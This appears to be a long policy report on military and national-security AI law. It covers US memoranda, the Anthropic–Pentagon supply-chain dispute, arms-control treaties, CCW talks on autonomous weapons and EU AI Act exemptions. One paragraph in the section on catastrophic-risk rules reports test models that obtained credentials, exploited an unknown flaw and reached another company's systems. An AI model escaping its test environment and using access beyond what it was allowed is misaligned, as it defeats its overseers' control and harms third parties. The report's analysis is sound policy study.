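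The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. Agencies could not use AI to estimate the civilian casualties of a planned strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. Stars and Stripes (2024) also reported a ban on automating the use of nuclear weapons.

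Other uses were "high-impact", which meant an agency could go ahead if it took precautions. They included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and determining a person's immigration status. DataGuidance lists the precautions as a risk assessment, tests in a realistic setting, trained operators and human oversight. Each agency also had to make an annual inventory of its high-impact uses. The testing requirement was stricter than British law, which does not require MI5 to test a model before using it to rank people. But the framework was a presidential policy, so the people it was meant to protect could not sue to enforce it, and the next president could withdraw it.

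On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". In the new memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the armed forces while rivals went ahead with little regard for human oversight.

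NSPM-11 has no comparable list of prohibited uses, though it forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because other law already prohibited such surveillance. The framework's ban on guessing someone's religion from their face, by contrast, applied even if no other law forbade it. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticizes it for giving agencies little information on how to do so.

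That criticism of the published text is fair, but more rules were due to follow. NSPM-11 ordered OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for these systems, to issue an AI policy within 90 days. The policy should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, so it could bring back testing and impact assessments. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which may contain limits or permissions that the public cannot read.

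### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It still allows a weapon to select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, if the weapon has passed realistic tests and senior officials have reviewed it, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems need no such review, including certain defences against incoming missiles, where a human operator would be too slow. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

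| Rule | What it does | Position after NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 (2025) | Govern agencies' ordinary use and purchase of AI | Kept; national security systems still exempt |
| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | Prohibited some national security uses and set precautions for others | Withdrawn |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Requires human judgment, testing and senior review for autonomous weapons | Stays until replaced; update due by 3 September 2026 |
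| AI policy for national security systems | To set governance and reporting duties | New; due by 3 September 2026 |
| Classified annex | Covers "sensitive national security issues" | New; due by 3 September 2026 |

The withdrawal did not affect the Constitution, the surveillance statutes or the law of war, which apply whether or not an agency uses AI. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But the directive and both presidential memoranda are the executive's instructions to itself, and NSPM-11 states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

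### Anthropic's two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest official account of what went wrong. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

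That autumn the department planned to add Claude to a new internal platform and asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if Amodei refused, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

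Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location records from commercial data brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to do so. Analysts could never read all those records, but a model could use them to build a profile of everyone in a city. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this if the department's lawyers considered it legal.

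In making the department's case, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He cited a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

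### What the government did

Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked these measures in March. To show how broad they were, she pointed out that the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and that a company with a Claude-based customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

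In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports their assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

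### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review designations under one of the laws.

| | District court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
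| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product, even with good motives |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once the department has deployed a model | It shapes each new version through training |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
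| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |

Lin struck down the designation before her and blocked both Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. She found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically, see how the department used Claude or switch off a deployed model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's behaviour also suggested that it did not really fear sabotage, since Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and her ruling did not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts.

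The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that motives were irrelevant under the broader 2018 law. The department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic could build further restrictions into them. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

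The two rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply chain risk, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its views. However, Lin was also judging Trump's order and the ban on dealings with contractors, which covered much more than the department's own purchases.

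The majority's reading of "manipulate" could allow a defence secretary to call almost any major AI developer a supply chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's statements indicated that it had other threats in mind.

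On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its information systems, including those its contractors run for it. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may do other business with Anthropic.

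### Should a vendor set the limits?

The government's argument is about democracy as much as reliability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, writing that "in our Republic" it is the president and the secretary who must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

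Joel Thayer made the argument more carefully in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. The point is serious because replacing a model that many units depend on takes months, and a company could change its terms at a bad moment. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would also have to know which model each tool used.

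It fits Anthropic's case less well. The department's terms had included both restrictions from the beginning, and the department had given the company a top secret facility clearance while those restrictions applied. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Refusing to sell a product for two purposes is closer to turning down business than to exercising a veto, although the real-time exceptions that Michael described would have been closer to a veto.

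The appeal to elected officials also supports the government's position less than it wanted, because Congress is elected too. Congress could decide whether agencies may analyse purchased data about Americans in bulk, or when a weapon may choose its own targets. Until it does, many of the limits under a contract for "all lawful uses" depend on executive policies that can change without a vote, as the framework's withdrawal showed. Anyone who thinks companies should not make these decisions therefore has good reason to want a statute.

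A contract can forbid what the law allows, and the parties can agree on one much faster than Congress can legislate. But Anthropic's restrictions depended on the department's honesty, since the company could not see what the department did with Claude. An American whom the department tracked in breach of the contract would probably never know, and would have little chance of enforcing the contract because they were not a party to it. The department could also buy from other companies, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater."

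NSPM-11 has since made such restrictions harder to negotiate. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially modify a system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. NSPM-11 may still allow an agency to promise not to use a model for surveillance, because the promise would not give the model's maker the technical means to block anything. Hegseth's "any lawful use" term rules out such a promise, at least in defence contracts.

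### The government as gatekeeper

The government gained influence over when companies could release their models while it was loosening the rules on its own use of AI. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

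A government that sees a dangerous model early can warn hospitals and power companies, or test whether the model helps people build weapons. Its staff have security clearances, which independent auditors usually lack. But governments also buy and use these models, and an intelligence agency may want to use the abilities that make a model dangerous. News reports in the district court's record indicate that the NSA began deploying Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for cyber defence, in April 2026, weeks after the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk.

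Suppose a company submits a model for government review, and the model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The published rules that limit the government's use of it depend on where officials run it. If a civilian agency runs it on an ordinary network, M-25-21 applies. If the NSA runs it as part of a national security system, NSPM-11 and any policy issued under it apply instead. NSPM-11 requires testing and respect for civil liberties, but it does not forbid an agency that receives a model for review from using it in its own operations. The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials for disclosing a company's confidential information without authority, not for using the model.

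The early-access framework may contain such a limit, or a company may have negotiated one, but outsiders cannot check. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

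## Treaties that bind military programmes

The EU's legislators left military AI to public international law, which they considered a better framework. International law can place strict limits on armed forces. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments have destroyed entire arsenals while foreign inspectors watched. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most governments have renounced nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their nuclear material. Both treaties have exemptions. No comparable treaty covers AI, though in November 2026 states agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons.

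### Inspecting chemical arsenals

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, and has no exemption for national security. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. In December 2021 it had 193 member states and had verified the destruction of over 98% of declared stockpiles (OPCW, 2021). The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023.

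Many toxic chemicals that can be used as weapons also have ordinary uses, such as chlorine, which purifies drinking water. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds only types and quantities that suit that purpose. The AI Act also depends on purpose, but a military purpose exempts an AI system from the Act, whereas an intention to poison people brings a chemical under the ban. The limit on quantities helps inspectors, who cannot observe a government's intentions but can tell that ten tonnes of nerve agent is more than a research laboratory needs.

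Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors routinely visit declared sites. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at a military base. The accused state cannot refuse, and only the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of receiving the request.

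Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection can protect its secrets through "managed access". It may remove papers, cover equipment, shut down computers and limit chemical analysis to a search for banned substances. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room is not being used to violate the treaty. These rules weaken the argument that secrecy requires a full exclusion from the law, but they have had little practical use. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

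Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have not prevented all cheating. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

### The exception for law enforcement

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may therefore use tear gas on a crowd, but the convention bans soldiers from using it as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the OPCW, which oversees the convention, reported that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas.

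States have disagreed for years about whether the exception also covers stronger chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics. Russian forces used one in 2002 to end the siege of a Moscow theatre. The chemical killed 129 hostages, according to a US State Department statement carried by Lokmat Times.

Russia held in 2018 that the Convention does not regulate such use by law enforcement. The wording gives this view some support, because "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. The opposing argument relies on the requirement that the types and quantities of chemicals suit the purpose. Nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person in a theatre inhales, so a dose that disables a gunman may kill a hostage nearby.

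In March 2021, the Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) analysed a draft decision, then backed by 32 states, on spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. As its title suggests, the paper treated the decision as a new prohibition, whereas the sponsors presented it as an interpretation of the existing one. By November the draft had more than 50 sponsors, according to the Swiss ambassador's *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). The OPCW's member states adopted it on 1 December as the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under it, spraying these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

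The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, with Russia among the opponents. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten may not feel bound by it. The decision covers only one class of chemicals and one way of delivering them, and police may still use tear gas, so the State Department went too far in saying the vote had effectively ended the exemption.

The department also supported the decision because it had long suspected some countries of hiding work on offensive weapons behind the exception for police. If an AI treaty bound armies but not police, a ministry could likewise develop a military system under a police label. The Convention's members could at least narrow the exception over Russia's objection, because a two-thirds majority is enough when they cannot reach consensus.

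### Nuclear material for submarines

The NPT is less equal because it lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other parties promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of their nuclear material. But the treaty bans only nuclear explosives, so it does not prohibit submarine reactors.

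Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it will not use the material for weapons or break an earlier promise to use it only peacefully. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will not apply. While the material is outside safeguards, the state reports its total quantity and composition to the IAEA. Safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must consent to the arrangement, but its consent must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

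Exempting naval fuel from safeguards worries inspectors because some naval reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. The IAEA's threshold for concern is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and a submarine can carry many times that amount. Its reactor may run for decades, during which inspectors cannot use their normal methods to confirm that the fuel is still on board. Governments also disagree about when the military activity begins. If it includes making the fuel, a state could withdraw material from safeguards long before any reactor needs it.

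No state had used paragraph 14 by 2021, when Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or make the fuel itself, and will receive the reactors as welded units. Brazil, which is developing its own submarine, plans to make its own fuel. Both countries opened talks with the IAEA about special arrangements. Neither is widely suspected of wanting nuclear weapons, but a less trusted government could ask for the same terms. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors.

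Even so, paragraph 14 requires more of a government than the AI Act's exclusion does. Under that exclusion, an intelligence service that takes a commercial AI model for secret work need not tell any regulator that it has done so, what it took or when the work ended.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 parties, and its protocols cover weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

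From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to discuss possible elements of an agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the report included a description of these weapons and a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of war, and that it also covered responsibility for violations and ways to reduce risks.

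The agreement contained less than many states had wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed several missing subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. These subjects matter especially for AI because a software update can substantially change a weapon after lawyers have approved it.

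In October seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee suggested allowing a year longer.

The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was scaled back from a draft protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

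| | Position before and during the conference |
|---|---|
| Supporters of a treaty | Binding prohibitions and restrictions, negotiated to a deadline |
| United States | Against binding rules; wants more expert work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges of practice |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; each state should choose its own methods of human control |

The American position is close to the Pentagon's directive, which requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining a minimum. In the March 2026 talks, the United States again declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. In September it said, according to the United Nations transcript, that further work would almost certainly need a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year. Russia sees large advantages in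 these weapons, and told the preparatory meeting that they could reduce harm under the law of war. Turkey was also resistant, saying in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

Supporters are much more numerous, but estimates vary with the question asked. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) put the number of states in favour of binding rules at about 100. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130. The CCW has fewer parties than that, so some of the 130 could not have voted in Geneva. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted only a little over 70 states that had said the experts' text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

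The parties now have two years to draw up an instrument. Conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that the process should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be binding or contain new prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

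Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, and that states serious about regulation must now pursue it elsewhere. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be viewed less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Drafting an instrument is an advance on discussing what one might contain. But the consensus rule still applies in 2028, and neither Russia nor the United States has indicated that it will accept binding limits by then.

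States have gone outside the CCW before. After it produced only weak rules on landmines, a group of governments negotiated a complete ban separately and opened it for signature in 1997. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything Russia would sign, but major military powers could again stay out and members could leave when they felt threatened. South Africa wants negotiations, but warned in September that moving them out of the CCW could deepen divisions.

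### Declarations without legal force

Governments have agreed more readily on non-binding principles than on binding rules. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration covers far more than weapons, but nobody checks whether these states comply.

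A separate series of summits, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed the declaration at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles, which are not legally binding and include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed the milder Seoul declaration 17 months earlier.

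### What AI lacks

The chemical and nuclear treaties had three advantages. Negotiators could define what they were limiting, inspectors could look for it, and the strongest states wanted the limits.

| | Defined object | Verification | Interest of the strongest states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes, by purpose, type and quantity | Declarations, routine visits, challenge inspections | Wanted to abolish them |
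| Nuclear material in states without the bomb | Yes, measured by weight and enrichment | Continuous accounting, except in some military uses | Wanted few nuclear powers |
| Autonomous weapons | In outline, since September 2026 | None agreed | Oppose binding rules, or have not committed to them |
| Other military AI | No agreed definition | None agreed | Limited to a few dangers |

Defining what a treaty would cover is the smallest obstacle. Negotiators could refine the description that the experts agreed on, and frontier-AI laws already define very large models by the computing power used to train them. But much military AI is neither a weapon nor a very large model. It includes software, often adapted from commercial products, that plans supply routes, translates intercepted calls or suggests targets.

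Compliance with a treaty on military AI would be hard to verify. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire may look just like one that does not, and a software update could remove the requirement overnight. Records of each attack might show what a weapon did, but the state that used it would hold them. Inspectors of AI models would have similar trouble, since a government could copy a model to another computer before they arrived. The large data centres used to train frontier models are easier to find, so proposals for a treaty on advanced AI often start with the chips inside them.

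States can agree to a treaty that has no verification system, but they may not comply with it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

The biggest difference is what the strongest states want. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Both had other ways to deter an attack. They had also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, so they promised to pursue disarmament and offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire the weapons. Autonomy, by contrast, is becoming more useful to armies, because a drone that finds its own target keeps working after the enemy jams its radio link.

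Rival states share some interests. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government also has little to gain from an AI system that its own officers cannot control. Binding rules on these dangers are more promising than rules on military AI as a whole, though states would still need a way to check compliance.

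### What falls between treaties and AI laws

The best argument for putting military AI in treaties instead of general AI laws is reciprocity. A treaty can bind both a country's own army and its enemy's, while a domestic law restricts only its own. Treaty negotiators also include military lawyers and engineers, whom a consumer regulator may lack. Britain told the September meeting that the CCW was uniquely suited to autonomous weapons because its work rests on the law of war. Those who want general AI laws to cover armies can answer that the treaty on autonomous weapons does not exist yet. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) lists the AI Act's exclusion of purely military systems among the gaps that legislators still have to close.

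Reciprocity is a weaker reason for excluding intelligence work, because no comparable treaty is under negotiation. Suppose an intelligence service uses a model to rank people in a foreign city as possible militants and gives the top names to the army. If an officer approves each strike, the model probably doesn't meet the December draft's description of an autonomous weapon, because a person intervenes before the attack. The law of war still governs the strike, but an instrument limited to autonomous weapons would not require anyone to test the ranking. If the service uses the same model only to decide whose phone to tap, the law of war may not apply at all.

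The CCW applies to armed conflicts, so a protocol under it would not normally cover a police robot that shot a gunman in peacetime. In the EU, the AI Act would apply to the robot, but the Act's list of high-risk uses has no entry for weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this gap because it forbids chemical weapons in peace as well as war. It treats police use as an exception that its members can interpret and narrow.

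Legislators could limit the gap by excluding military AI only where an international instrument regulates it. Neither the AI Act nor the Framework Convention does this.

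## Whether the exemptions put states' own AI development beyond catastrophic-risk rules

An agreement on autonomous weapons would limit what armies do with AI in war, but a frontier model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. One criticism of the exemptions concerns this earlier stage. It has four steps:

1. Laws on catastrophic risk impose their duties on companies.
2. States fund, buy or build advanced AI to gain an advantage over other states.
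3. The exemptions cover that work.
4. The laws therefore miss one source of the danger, and may drive risky work towards it.

Several writers make parts of this argument. Arda thinks leaving purely military systems unregulated could greatly increase geopolitical risks. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, warn that secrecy may keep intelligence agencies from properly testing their AI against cyberattacks, and ask whether military AI could get out of control. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that putting security threats ahead of safety will itself cause security failures, because general-purpose models give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems that contain them. These works are mostly about AI that armies and agencies already use. Extending the argument to frontier models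 requires showing that the danger arises during development, whoever the developer is.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown security flaw and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. If they are right, a state laboratory could make the same mistake. It might run such tests more often than a company, since an intelligence service has its own reasons to find out how well a model breaks into computers.

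### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and the strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

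According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave (*Article 55*, reprinted by activeMind.legal). The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (GGI, an alliance of professional firms).

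The duties can begin before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the computing power they will need before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission considers a model's life to start with that run and expects the developer to keep assessing the risks until the model goes out of use. A critic of the exemptions would want a state laboratory to do much the same.

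### Systems and models

The military and national security exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI "systems" but does not mention models. In the text reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) name both "AI systems" and "AI models", so the legislators named models when they wanted to include them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* explains that a model is a component, which becomes a system once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. Read literally, Article 2(3) excludes a defence ministry's chatbot but leaves the model inside it under the Act.

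Some practitioners separate the two similarly. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide by the compliance software company Modulos, says the general-purpose AI duties fall separately on the model's provider. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, is likewise meant for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems".

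A government could reply that the opening sentence of Article 2(3) protects member states' national security powers without distinguishing between systems and models. Letting the Commission demand test results for a model trained for an intelligence service would arguably interfere with those powers. The courts have not settled the question. Christoph Winter, general editor of a legal commentary on these provisions, said that many of the most consequential ones allow more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

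Even on the literal reading, the Act's duties apply only once a provider places a model on the market, which has to happen "in the course of a commercial activity". A public authority can be a provider, but an army that trains a model for its own use is hard to describe as engaged in commercial activity.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines the same problem for companies that keep their best models to themselves. These models can be more advanced than those available to the public. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo finds the best argument for covering such models in recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, even for internal use. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential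 to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the Act's duties.

Pistillo's argument would cover a civilian ministry that trained a very large model and gave its staff a chatbot based on it. It works less well for an army, because it depends on putting a system into service, and Article 2(3) excludes the army's system. It seems more natural to say that if the Act does not apply to a system, starting to use that system cannot trigger duties under the Act. One could reply that the army has in fact put the system into service, and that the exclusion removes only the duties attached to the system. But a court would also hesitate to give the Commission oversight of a secret military model on the basis of a recital.

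The research exemptions might also cover a state laboratory. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model or system enters service or reaches the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. He suggests, by analogy with EU chemicals law, that it covers small experiments under controlled conditions, such as training a model to misbehave to study why, but not work meant to make AI products more capable.

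### One frontier model in three situations

A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train is above the thresholds in the EU, California and South Korea. The table shows which duties apply to such a model if a company sells it to the public, if the company also adapts it for a defence ministry, and if a state laboratory builds it for military use and never sells it.

| | EU | California | South Korea |
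|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public | Notify, evaluate, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety plan and risk summaries, report incidents | Identify, assess and reduce risks |
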